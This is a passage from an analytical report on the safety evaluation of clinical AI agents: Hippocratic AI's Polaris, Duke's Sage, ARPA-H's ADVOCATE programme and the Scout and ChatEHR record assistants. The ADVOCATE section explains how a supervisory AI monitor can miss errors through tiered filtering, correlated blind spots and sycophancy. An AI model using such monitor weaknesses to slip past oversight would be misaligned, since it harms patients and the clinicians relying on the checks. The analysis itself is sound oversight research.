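Only flagged concerns move up the tiers, so an error may never reach a reviewer if the nurse playing the patient overlooks it. Nurses are good at noticing a wrong dose, but they may be less likely to notice that the agent skipped a question it should have asked, especially if they volunteered the answer. A nurse playing a patient with a blood clot knows to mention a swollen calf, whereas a real patient might talk about having trouble climbing stairs.

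The company's table of results covers four versions and a human comparison:

| Advice given | Human clinicians | Polaris 1.0 | Polaris 2.0 | Polaris 3.0 | Polaris 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.16% | 93.23% | 98.75% | 99.38% | 99.90% |
| Wrong but harmless | 14.72% | 4.55% | 1.02% | 0.55% | 0.10% |
| Could cause minor harm | 4.12% | 1.83% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0 |
| Could cause severe harm | 0 | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0 | 0 |
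| Could cause death | 0 | 0.06% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Polaris 2.0 gave correct advice much more often than the human clinicians did, but some of its advice could have caused severe harm, and none of theirs could have. A hospital that compared only the rates of correct advice would have missed this difference. However, the clinicians' results are hard to interpret because the company does not report how many clinicians it tested or what they had to do. If they handled only a few hundred calls, the absence of severely harmful advice would be weak evidence that clinicians rarely give it.

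The company's published figures conflict on whether the update from Polaris 1.0 to Polaris 2.0 made the most dangerous errors more common. In the table above, the share of advice that risked severe harm fell from 0.32% to 0.10%. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a preprint from March 2025, reports that it rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, even though the share of correct advice improved from 96.79%. The text of the 2026 paper adds a third set of figures, with 99.58% correct advice in the "final version", which matches neither Polaris 3.0 nor Polaris 4.0.

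The last increase, from 99.38% to 99.90%, may compare different kinds of calls. The Polaris 3.0 figure matches the preprint's result for test calls, while Mukherjee and colleagues describe the Polaris 4.0 figure as covering "all connected calls", which suggests calls with real patients. If so, part of the gain could come from the real calls being easier.

None of these sources breaks down the severity of errors by type of call or care setting. In an invented example, 90% of calls are about appointments and 10% are follow-up after a hospital stay. If the agent gives wrong advice in 0.02% of appointment calls and 0.82% of follow-up calls, the overall rate is 0.10%, the same as for Polaris 4.0. A hospital that bought the agent for follow-up calls would then see about eight times the error rate it expected.

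### How far the test results go

The figures in Mukherjee and colleagues' paper support the claim that large-scale testing helped the company find and reduce the errors its test callers noticed. They do not support the paper's broader conclusion that thorough testing before deployment "can ensure AI safety in healthcare settings".

The tests found no advice that could cause severe harm, but they don't rule out rare errors. The paper does not give the number of calls to the final version, but its reported margin of error, ±0.05 percentage points around 99.58%, implies about 60,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 60,000 calls without severe harm are compatible with a true rate of up to 1 in 20,000, or up to 500 pieces of potentially severely harmful advice over 10 million patient calls. The real number could well be zero, but the upper bound may also be too low, because each clinician made an average of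 47 calls and may have repeated similar scenarios.

The company also used earlier versions of the system with patients before its tests produced these zeros. In Hippocratic AI's launch announcement, its chief executive, Munjal Shah, said that Polaris 3.0 drew on more than 1.85 million patient calls made with versions 1.0 and 2.0. Testers found advice that risked severe harm in both versions. The test rates may not apply to those calls, since the tests included emergencies while many real calls were probably routine, and staff may have monitored some of them. In *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, said that over 95% of patient calls could run on "auto-pilot".

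The share of calls that the agent escalated, either at once or for review within 24 hours, also fell, from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% that August. The company considers this an improvement because unnecessary transfers take up nurses' time. Whether it is safe depends on how many necessary transfers the agent misses. At the reported rates, 10,000 calls would include 77 escalations and 7 errors in deciding whether to escalate. Mukherjee and colleagues classify all these errors as harmless but don't say whether they were missed cases or needless transfers. If all 7 were needless transfers, the agent would have missed nobody who needed a human, but if all 7 were missed cases and all 77 escalations were justified, it would have missed 7 of 84 such patients, or 8%.

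Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* states that more than 200 million live interactions confirm the results of simulated testing. That confirmation depends on somebody noticing when advice goes wrong. Duke University's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) warns that existing patient safety monitoring systems have difficulty detecting problems caused by AI, since they often rely on clinicians, patients and families to spot them. Hippocratic AI could get better evidence by linking a random sample of calls to later emergency visits and deaths, and reporting the results separately for each type of call.

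The system has changed again since these tests. The current version, Polaris 6.0, has a core model of 671 billion parameters, compared with 300 billion in Polaris 4.0. Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* reports 775,000 test calls to date and the same 99.90% rate of correct advice. Each version needs to be tested again because severe errors may have increased between the first two versions.

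### Duke Cancer Institute's expansion to eight locations

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina announced a similar move with a different product. After a pilot, it will use Sage, an AI voice agent from Ellipsis Health, at all eight of its locations, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. Sage asks callers why they are ringing and filters out requests that aren't clinical. In the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26%, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, and the institute expects to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year.

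These figures measure workload. A fall in calls doesn't show that nurses get to sick patients sooner, though they may well do so if they spend less time on appointments. Nor does it show that the agent sends them the right calls. Yesil gives the example of a slight fever, which can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection in someone having chemotherapy. A patient might mention it only in passing while asking to move an appointment.

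Out of every 1,000 calls, 490 that used to go straight to a nurse now go somewhere else first. If 2.74% of those callers mention a symptom, as in Hippocratic AI's scheduling calls, the agent has to recognise roughly 13 callers with symptoms. The true number is probably higher because cancer patients have more symptoms than most callers. Duke could estimate how many the agent misses by having nurses listen to a random sample of the calls it did not send to them.

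The calls that do reach a nurse carry a different risk, because the nurse starts with information the agent collected. The STAT opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* describes handoffs as some of the riskiest moments in health care and predicts that they will matter more as chatbots take patients' histories. If the agent records only "tired, wants an earlier visit", the nurse may not think to ask about fever.

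Expanding from a pilot to eight locations can change the agent's risks even though the software, the institute and the specialty stay the same. Cancer clinics can differ in the treatments they give, the languages their patients speak, their distance from an emergency department and who answers an escalated call in the evening. Each of these differences can affect how often the agent makes a mistake or how much harm the mistake does. For instance, Mukherjee and colleagues note that general Arabic speech recognition often gets more than 30% of words wrong in the names of medicines.

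The company Reimagine Care has built its service around such differences. It combines AI-supported triage with specialist cancer nurses and tries to send each call to the right site and clinician (Caffrey, 2026, *Reimagine Care Pitches a “Travel Desk” for Patients Between Cancer Visits*). Its work with a large Texas practice now includes patients receiving CAR T-cell therapy, which uses the patient's own modified immune cells. Fever in these patients can signal a severe immune reaction, so a rule for how quickly to escalate a fever may need to change even if the clinic and the agent stay the same.

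A change in the agent's task could matter more for safety than a change of location. Sage can carry out any assessment a customer configures, including follow-up after a hospital stay, according to Ellipsis Health (2026). In April the company added triage protocols from another firm, Clearstep, and said they would extend Sage from routine wellness calls to assessing symptoms in real time. If a hospital used Sage to sort calls and later to assess symptoms, results from the first use would provide very little evidence about the safety of the second.

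### Safeguards for the agent, data, patient and clinician

*Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that a hospital could use to plan such a move. A task force of experts from industry, universities and clinical informatics looked for risks shared by five use cases, then grouped the safeguards into four levels. The last column below adds examples of what a cancer centre might check at each new location.

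| Level | Safeguards in the framework | Example of a local check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Checks on transcription, answers grounded in reliable sources, compulsory checklists for conversations, tests for demographic bias, and adversarial tests of the triggers for escalation | Does speech recognition work for the accents and languages of local callers? |
| Data | Secure identity checks, good data, shared technical standards and strict governance | Can the agent see which treatment the patient had last week? |
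| Patient | Fair access, a check that the agent suits the patient, and clear routes to a human | Can a confused or deaf patient reach a nurse without going through the agent? |
| Clinician | Alerts ranked by priority, clear legal responsibility, output that fits the workflow, and the power to overrule the agent | Does someone see an urgent alert when the clinic is closed? |

The developer can do much of the work on the agent centrally. The safeguards for patients and clinicians depend far more on the site, because even a correct decision to escalate doesn't help if nobody answers the telephone. Hippocratic AI's published results are mostly about the agent, while Duke's are about clinicians' workload.

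The framework lists the checks that experts agreed on, but it is not evidence that those checks prevent harm. Jayaraman and colleagues also call for a balance between catching every real problem and avoiding false alarms. Duke might set that balance centrally by requiring the agent to ask all chemotherapy patients about fever and, if they report one, to send them to a nurse. Each of the eight locations would then have to show that it has enough nurses to take those calls.

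## The ADVOCATE programme's supervisory agent

Hippocratic AI makes both its telephone agents and the models that check them, whereas a US government programme called ADVOCATE pays separate teams to build clinical agents and the system that supervises them. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds ambitious medical technology, opened the programme in January 2026. It wants agents that look after people with heart failure and can change their prescriptions. It also wants a supervisory agent, a separate AI system that monitors the clinical agents and can stop an action or send it to a clinician. ARPA-H intends the supervisory agent to work for any disease, so hospitals could use it as a central check on many different agents.

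ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026, and there are no results yet, so the case for the supervisory agent rests on the programme's design and on research into how well AI systems check each other.

### The heart-failure agents and the awards

In heart failure, the heart can't pump enough blood for the body's needs. Doctors treat it with four classes of drug, raising the doses in steps over months while checking blood pressure and kidney function. According to *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026), only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four classes, and 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties have no cardiologist.

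ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), which invited bids, describes an agent that a doctor would prescribe to a patient for use between appointments. The agent would read the health record and data from wearable devices, answer questions, rearrange appointments and suggest diagnoses. It would also issue and change some prescriptions on its own. The original plan covered both heart failure and recovery from a heart attack, but a later amendment limited the agents to heart failure, according to Apadula's *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*.

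ARPA-H selected six teams:

| Team | Job | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Heart-failure agent | A voice agent that relies on a rule-based engine for clinical decisions |
| Tempus AI | Heart-failure agent | An extension of its patient app, Olivia, with closer analysis when a patient's health changes |
| UpDoc | Heart-failure agent | A conversational agent whose every proposed action must pass rules written by clinicians |
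| Stanford University | Supervisory agent | Three stages of checks, described below |
| Duke University | Deployment and testing | Five health systems and rural sites, using Epic and Oracle records |
| Kaiser Permanente | Deployment and testing | 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics, using Epic records |

ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the $62.7 million ADVOCATE programme. UpDoc will receive up to $9.2 million (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*), and Kaiser Permanente expects up to $16 million.

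The teams have 12 months to build prototypes, another 12 to prepare them for the US regulator, the FDA, and 15 for trials with patients. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory will independently test the systems late in each of the first two phases, with synthetic patients at first and human users later. ARPA-H can then drop the weaker teams. It can do this for the heart-failure agents because three teams are competing to build them, but only Stanford is building a supervisor, so ARPA-H will have no other to compare it with or fall back on.

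Each health system will adapt the clinical agent and the supervisor to its own workflows, and will decide which high-risk actions still need a clinician's approval. ARPA-H expects much of this customisation to happen in the trial phase, after the independent tests, so good scores in those tests won't show that a hospital's own version is safe. DCRI, the Duke institute that leads one of the two deployment projects, plans to evaluate the supervisor as well as the agents it monitors.

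### How the supervisor would handle one decision

A hypothetical 68-year-old man with heart failure takes 25 mg of spironolactone a day. The drug protects his heart but also raises the potassium in his blood, and very high potassium can stop the heart. He is doing well, and the agent proposes doubling his dose. Before the new prescription goes out, the supervisor has to judge several things:

- how urgently ill he is, which ARPA-H calls acuity;
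- how much harm the higher dose could do, and how much harm could follow from leaving the dose alone;
- whether the agent has its facts right, such as his latest potassium result;
- how uncertain the agent's conclusion is, for instance because that result is six weeks old.

The supervisor then lets the prescription go ahead or sends it to a clinician with a summary. It also logs everything the agent does and watches for a decline in the agent's clinical reasoning. If it finds one, it stops the agent for analysis and switches it to a "safe mode", which ARPA-H doesn't define. A sensible version would let the agent keep answering simple questions but send every treatment decision to staff.

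Failures to act are harder to intercept than wrong prescriptions. If the man says he has gained three kilograms in a week, which suggests that fluid is building up, the agent might only tell him to weigh himself again on Monday. The supervisor would have no prescription to block and could catch the mistake only by reading the conversation. ARPA-H requires the supervisor to evaluate what patients say as well as what the agent does.

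Stanford's supervisor will have three stages, each using more computing power than the last. The first filters for unusual cases or behaviour, the second applies fixed rules, and the third is an auditing agent that researches a recommendation in depth and gives reasons for its verdict on each claim.

If only suspicious cases reach the auditor, the system can catch only the errors that the earlier stages flag, much as tier 1 limited Tiered Agentic Oversight. Suppose the first two stages flag 80% of serious errors and the auditor recognises 99% of those. The system then catches 79%, and even a perfect auditor would raise that only to 80%. An outlier filter is also poor at catching mistakes that the agent makes constantly, because they look normal. Stanford could find both problems by sending the auditor a random sample of unflagged decisions.

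### The required scores

ARPA-H set these targets for the supervisor:

| Measure | First phase (12 months) | Second phase (24 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the clinical agent is accurate | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Recognising high-quality treatment recommendations | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Measuring how often the agent hallucinates | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Judging the uncertainty of a clinical conclusion | Above 85% | Above 95% |
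| Judging acuity and the risk of an intervention | Above 90% | Above 97% |
| Judging whether tasks went to the right member of staff | Above 90% | Above 97% |
| Quality of summaries for clinicians, out of 100 | Above 80 | Above 95 |
| Clinicians' acceptance of the app, out of 100 | Above 80 | Above 90 |
| Response time | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |

The time limit is demanding. Tiered Agentic Oversight took far longer, and an agent that does in-depth research probably will too. Either some actions will wait for the auditor, or it will check them afterwards. Setting the limit by type of decision would make more sense, since a new dose of spironolactone can wait ten minutes but a caller with chest pain can't.

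The heart-failure agents have their own targets. Their serious error rate must be below 5% in the first phase and below 3% in the second, and they must do at least about as well as cardiologists on diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy. ARPA-H's table doesn't specify whether the error rate is per action, per conversation or per patient, which makes a large difference for someone who uses the agent every day for a year.

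None of the supervisor's scores distinguishes a missed error from a false alarm.

### How many errors get past the supervisor

In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 100,000 actions, and 3,000 of them (3%) contain a serious error. That rate is about the most that ARPA-H would accept at the end of the second phase. If the supervisor detects 95% of these errors, it misses 150. If it shares blind spots with the agent and detects only 70%, it misses 900. If it also stops 5% of the 97,000 sound actions, it sends 4,850 of them to clinicians unnecessarily.

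For *N* actions, an error rate *e*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the general formulas are

$$\text{errors that pass} = N e (1-d)$$

$$\text{actions sent to clinicians} = N\,[\,e d + (1-e) f\,]$$

The table adds two more invented supervisors and shows the share of all actions that each one judges correctly.

| Supervisor | Serious errors that pass | Sound actions sent to clinicians | Actions judged correctly |
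|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95%, with 5% false alarms | 150 | 4,850 | 95.0% |
| Detects 70%, with 5% false alarms | 900 | 4,850 | 94.3% |
| Detects 70%, with 2% false alarms | 900 | 1,940 | 97.2% |
| Approves everything | 3,000 | 0 | 97.0% |

Since 97% of actions are sound, a supervisor that approved everything would exceed the required 95% accuracy. ARPA-H doesn't say how to calculate the score, and evaluators can rule out this result by testing the supervisor on cases with many more errors. A hospital should still ask for separate detection and false-alarm rates, and for the detection rate on the most dangerous errors.

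The hospital would also find it hard to notice a drop in detection by watching its own workload. Clinicians receive 7,700 actions at 95% detection, 37% of which contain a real error, and 6,950 at 70% detection. This fall of about a tenth in the number of actions could easily look like an improvement in the agent, much as Hippocratic AI welcomed a fall in its escalations.

If the agent takes the 100,000 actions over a year, clinicians normally review about 21 of its 274 daily actions. In safe mode, they could have to review all 274. A health system therefore needs a plan for staffing these reviews before it turns the agent on, or the extra reviews meant to prevent wrong treatment will delay care.

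### Independence and shared blind spots

ARPA-H gives two reasons for developing the supervisor independently. The first is overfitting, in which a supervisor trained alongside one agent could adapt to that agent's behaviour and perform poorly with others. The second is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what they are shown. An organisation could bid to build both systems, but only through separate, technically independent proposals.

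*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they could correct the same errors when these came from someone else. It tested older models, but the result is some evidence for giving the check to a separate system.

Separate systems can still make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, with more overlap in errors between models that share a developer or base architecture.

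A small correlation is enough to do a lot of damage. Let *p* be the agent's error rate and *q* the supervisor's, counting both missed errors and false alarms. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of actions on which both are wrong is

$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

With *p* = 3% and *q* = 5%, independent errors (ρ = 0) give 0.15%, which is the 150 errors in the example above. A correlation of 0.2 gives about 0.9%, or 900 errors. The supervisor's overall accuracy is 95% in both cases, so the correlation can't be detected from accuracy alone.

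A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of models that judged the same claims, and suggests that it may be higher when one model judges another's writing. With a correlation of 0.25, the formula predicts that about 1,080 errors would get through. Clinical decisions are a different task, so this is only a rough guide. Using models from different families lowered the correlation, but the models still shared some errors. Detectors that read the models' internal activity reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as before.

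Under ADVOCATE's design, the supervisor and the agents it oversees could share blind spots in several ways. ARPA-H has ruled out building new foundation models, so the teams must use existing ones, and only a few companies make the best models. UpDoc (2026) announced that Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA had joined its project. If Stanford also chose an OpenAI model, the supervisor and one of its agents could have the same gaps, even though different organisations built them. The same health systems will also supply both the supervisor and the agents with patient records and clinician feedback.

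The rule engines at Atman and UpDoc should help, because fixed rules and language models tend to fail in different ways. Atman's engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and records the logic behind each recommendation, so a supervisor or a cardiologist can check it. But a language model still reads the record and interprets what the patient says. If it misses a kidney test in a scanned letter, the engine applies the correct rule to incomplete data, and a supervisor that reads the letter with a similar model may miss the test too.

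More varied models would not help if the record is incomplete, as with the outdated medication list in the earlier example. Suppose another clinic has prescribed trimethoprim, an antibiotic that also raises potassium, to the man on spironolactone. If the record omits that prescription, both systems could approve the higher dose. Requiring a new potassium test before any dose increase might prevent this.

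Independence also has a drawback. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an overseer that shares the weights of the model it watches, so it can draw on the full computation behind each answer. Outside models trained on the same data did substantially worse at reporting what the watched model had done. But an overseer with the same weights may also have the same gaps in medical knowledge, so this result doesn't refute ARPA-H's argument. The shared-weight overseer would be better at finding out whether an agent had skipped a check, while an outside supervisor would be better placed to question the agent's medical judgment. A health system could use both, though ADVOCATE doesn't require it.

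### From heart failure to any disease

ARPA-H's programme web page, *ADVOCATE*, states a long-term aim of AI care for all chronic conditions. The supervisor is central to that aim because it is supposed to work with any clinical agent. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* notes that the supervisor will benefit from a wider range of data than the heart-failure agents need. But the programme will tune and validate it on cardiovascular care, and since the amendment the target patients are people with heart failure. The trials can therefore show that the supervisor works for heart failure, but not that it works for diabetes, cancer or depression.

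The supervisor's log, its connection to the health record and its mechanism for stopping an agent should transfer well to other specialties, because they do much the same job in each. Its judgement of risk is much less likely to transfer. For example, a moderate rise in creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is expected after a patient with heart failure starts certain drugs, and is usually no reason to stop them. In someone with a transplanted kidney, the same rise can mean that the body is rejecting the kidney. A supervisor that has learned from cardiologists' feedback to let such results pass could make a serious mistake in a transplant clinic.

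The base-rate problem that affects sepsis alarms also applies to the supervisor. If it monitored a safer agent, with serious errors in 0.5% of actions instead of 3%, the share of referrals containing a real error would fall from more than one in three to fewer than one in eleven. Clinicians might then start approving referrals without much thought.

The evidence is also limited to care at home. Patients can join the trials from a clinic or shortly before leaving hospital, but the agent manages their care at home, where most dose changes can wait a day. In an emergency department, a doctor may need a decision within minutes, and holding back a sound action can itself be dangerous. A health system would need new evidence before using the supervisor there, even for patients with heart failure.

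In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, gave a good reason for starting with one disease: the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure. The same reasoning makes a supervisor that covers every disease hard to validate, and Warraich expects it to be the harder of the two systems to develop. ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify the supervisor as a tool for evaluating medical devices, a status that a later section on the rules explains.

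### Replacing the clinician's prior approval

Today a clinician usually has to approve an AI system's recommendation before anyone acts on it. ARPA-H says the supervisor's overarching goal is to move past this arrangement. It argues that there are too few cardiologists to adjust the drugs of millions of patients every few weeks, and that an agent that needs a cardiologist's approval for each step doesn't remove the shortage. Patients also come to harm while they wait for dose increases that are months overdue. In the illustrative example, the supervisor would cut the number of actions for review from 100,000 to 7,700.

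Warraich also argued for monitoring after launch, telling Forbes that people will use the technology differently in real life than in a clinical trial. A trial alone therefore can't establish that the technology stays safe.

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, supports wider access to heart treatment but objects to autonomous AI care "without clear physician oversight". Whyte said heart care is complex and mistakes can be life-threatening, Fierce Healthcare reported. According to Hodson, Atman's own chief medical officer, Rahul Deo, likewise warned that one wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, a kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

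Whether the supervisor is safer than prior approval depends on how many errors clinicians catch when they have to approve everything. If busy clinicians caught 80% of the 3,000 serious errors, 600 would get through. A supervisor that caught 95% would then be much safer than prior approval, while one that caught 70% would be more dangerous. These figures are invented, but this is the comparison that matters, and ARPA-H's targets don't include it.

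The selection criteria could also encourage the teams to build a less safe supervisor. Apadula reports that the amendment made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in judging bids for both the agents and the supervisor. A supervisor looks more automated when it sends fewer cases to clinicians, but it may send fewer because it recognises sound decisions more reliably or because it misses more bad ones.

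The trials will measure outcomes that matter to patients, including hospital admissions, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease and serious adverse events. ARPA-H wants each health system to assign patients at random to the agent or to usual care. That design would provide much stronger evidence than most clinical agents have, but it tests the agent and the supervisor together. If patients do better than under usual care, the trials won't show how much the supervisor contributed, or whether patients would have done even better with a clinician approving each change.

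Kaiser Permanente's plan is more cautious than the programme's goal. Its researchers will first test agents on existing records, then introduce the accurate ones into care under cardiologists' oversight. A pilot and a randomised trial of about 2,500 patients will follow. In the trial, half the patients and their doctors will get the agent's help with treatment decisions. The agent's role seems to be advising doctors, so a good result would be weak evidence about an agent that prescribes on its own. The trial is also too small to rule out rare harms. If none of the roughly 1,250 patients in the agent's group suffered a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as 0.24%.

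Kaiser and Duke could test the supervisor directly at modest cost. The supervisor could run in silent mode while clinicians still approve every action, and specialists could review a random sample of 2,000 actions it would have let through. In the illustrative example, they would expect to find about 3 serious errors if the supervisor detects 95% of such errors and about 19 if it detects 70%. That difference is large enough to see before clinicians stop approving every action, and each hospital could repeat the test for a new disease or care setting.

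## Scout and ChatEHR, record assistants for whole health systems

Scout and ChatEHR, two assistants already in wide use, only answer questions about the patient record, whereas the ADVOCATE agents are supposed to change prescriptions. Duke Health in North Carolina, which will also help test the ADVOCATE agents, uses Scout, and Stanford Health Care in California uses ChatEHR. Staff open a patient's record, type a request in ordinary language and decide what to do with the answer. Safety assurance is difficult because staff in dozens of departments can ask almost anything.

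### How each assistant finds its answers

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) built Scout around an orchestrator, which Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, describe. If a doctor asks whether a new drug affected a patient's kidneys, Scout works roughly as follows:

1. The orchestrator decides which parts of the record it needs and plans the search.
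2. It finds the date when the patient started the drug, then looks for kidney tests around that date.
3. It writes an answer and attaches a citation to each claim.
4. The doctor can click a citation to open an "evidence card", which shows the original result or passage.

Each request covers one patient, and Scout keeps no memory between requests.

ChatEHR has a simpler design. The user chooses the types of data and the period, and ChatEHR puts that part of the record directly into the language model's input (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*). Some records run to 20 million tokens, more than a model can read at once, so ChatEHR splits them into pieces, processes the pieces in parallel and combines the results. There is no search step that could miss a note, but the model can still overlook one. By the definition Xu and colleagues use,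 Scout is clearly an agent, while ChatEHR's chat is closer to ordinary question answering.

Stanford's assistant also lacked citations when it launched. Armitage (2025) reported in June that they were in development, and Shah and colleagues still list them as planned. Without them, a user who doubts a claim has to search the record. Citations would help users check what an answer contains, but they would not reveal omissions, such as a blood thinner missing from a summary.

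Duke and Stanford both require users to complete training before they get access. Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts on 9 July 2026, mainly for physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants), who first had to complete an 11-minute online course. That expansion did not include registered nurses, though some had used Scout earlier. Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025. It had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

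### Open requests and fixed tasks

Stanford also runs seven "automations", each applying a fixed prompt to a fixed kind of data. One screens 600 charts to find the 10 to 40 patients who may qualify for hospice care in the hospital. Others look for infections after surgery or sort referrals. Automated requests make up about 60% of ChatEHR's use. Duke's nearest equivalent is the SmartTask, a prompt that a user saves and recalls with a typed shortcut.

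A hospital can test a fixed task against known answers, and two small, early Stanford pilots show why each task needs its own test. In the first, with 29 patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, two thirds of the summaries prepared before appointments were usable. In the second, with six nurses as reviewers, only one in eight of the end-of-shift summaries drafted for nurses was usable. The clinic tool read a year of notes, while the nursing tool read one shift's measurements, drugs and results.

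In routine use, clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they reviewed and 78% of those for shared care after surgery. These rates resemble positive predictive values and don't count eligible patients the automation missed.

### Scout's trial and first 11 months

Scout has better evidence than most such tools. In Gao and colleagues' trial, 20 staff members from seven specialties each worked through ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record alone. Cases took about 6 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without. Senior physicians scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which method had produced them. Accuracy and relevance were no worse with Scout, within a margin of half a point, and completeness was 0.84 points higher.

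Participants had instructions to verify their work, so the result applies to careful users. Only four people did the emergency medicine task, and the trial was too small to compare specialties, so it can't show whether Scout is as reliable in an emergency department as in a kidney clinic.

Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, then studied everyday use of Scout. They analysed logs from 10 September 2025 to 6 August 2026, in which 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patient records. They did not measure clinical outcomes or retest accuracy, so their results can't show whether Scout helped or harmed patients.

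Use differed between professional roles:

| Role | Users | Tasks | Distinctive pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians | 1,084 | 30,657 | 51% of tasks asked for a summary or synthesis |
| Residents and fellows | 638 | 22,691 | 20% asked Scout to extract specified items, the highest share |
| Advanced practice providers | 597 | 14,564 | 22% asked for a draft or rewrite, and 33% used a SmartTask |
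| Registered nurses | 148 | 5,349 | 43% asked Scout to evaluate or work something out |
| Other clinical staff | 168 | 7,204 | 39% reused a prompt that nobody had saved as a SmartTask |

The nurses had all joined through the trial or early access, so they may not be typical.

The study provides much less evidence about care settings. Users came from 38 specialty categories, the largest being general internal and hospital medicine (15%) and general outpatient or children's practice (11%). But a hospital specialist may also see clinic patients, and reviewers couldn't reliably tell the phase of care from the wording of a request. Duke could fix this by adding the patient's location to each log entry.

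Half of Scout's answers took about 40 seconds or longer, and one in ten took more than two and a half minutes, which is too slow for a team treating a patient in cardiac arrest.

### How Stanford measures errors

Shah and colleagues use a language model to check ChatEHR's summaries. Their software splits each summary and the patient's record into short overlapping pieces. For each piece of the summary, it finds up to 200 pieces of the record with similar meaning, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether these support the summary's claims. An unsupported claim counts as a hallucination if the record contains nothing like it, or as an inaccuracy if the record contradicts it.

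| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

Typical errors in the pilot were events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values and actions credited to the wrong person. The judge was also instructed to rate possible harm, but Shah and colleagues don't report any such ratings. The method doesn't count omissions.

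The judge model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues applied a similar method to 70 Scout outputs, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and checked five of them by hand. The judge had flagged 17 of the 187 claims in those five outputs as unsupported. The record supported 11 of the 17. Two more were correct but lacked a proper citation, and four were real errors, such as relying on an old note that a newer one contradicted. The judge missed no errors in this small sample.

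If Stanford's judge raised false alarms at the same rate, the true figure would be about 0.8 unsupported claims per summary, not 2.33. But Stanford used a different judge, and five outputs are too few to justify a correction. These automated checks can help detect a rise in errors, but people need to review a sample before anyone treats the count as an error rate.

For continuing checks, Stanford monitors three things:

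- **System integrity:** whether requests finish, how long they take and whether data still arrive correctly. The team periodically extracts some patients' records again to detect a broken data feed.
- **Performance:** whether answers are still accurate. For automations, the team repeats a test with known answers whenever a model changes. For chat, it relies on user feedback and the summary checks above.
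- **Impact:** whether anyone acts on the output. For example, half of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable for shared surgical care were then seen by that service.

### How actual use drifts from approved use

Suppose a hospital tests an assistant on the request "summarise this admission" and approves it for finding and summarising information. A doctor makes that request for a patient who has had a bleed. The next day she asks for the likely cause of the bleed, and a day later she asks whether the patient can safely restart a blood thinner. The software, user and patient are the same, but the last request is for treatment advice, which the hospital didn't test and its approval doesn't cover.

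Scout's logs suggest that requests like these are common. Yeh and colleagues describe Scout as a tool that does not diagnose or recommend treatment, yet in 14.7% of tasks (11,794), users asked it to evaluate or derive something. These included harmless arithmetic and study eligibility checks, but also risk assessments and recommendations. The study doesn't show how many tasks were of each type or how Scout responded.

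Stanford tries to limit drift through ChatEHR's standing instructions, which tell the model to answer only from the patient's notes and not to fill gaps with general medical knowledge. This is a weaker control than the fixed rules in RadOnc-Agent because a model can fail to follow instructions. Stanford also sorts chat requests by task and found 849 kinds. Only ten of the twenty most common matched a task in MedHELM, the medical benchmark Stanford had used to help choose its models.

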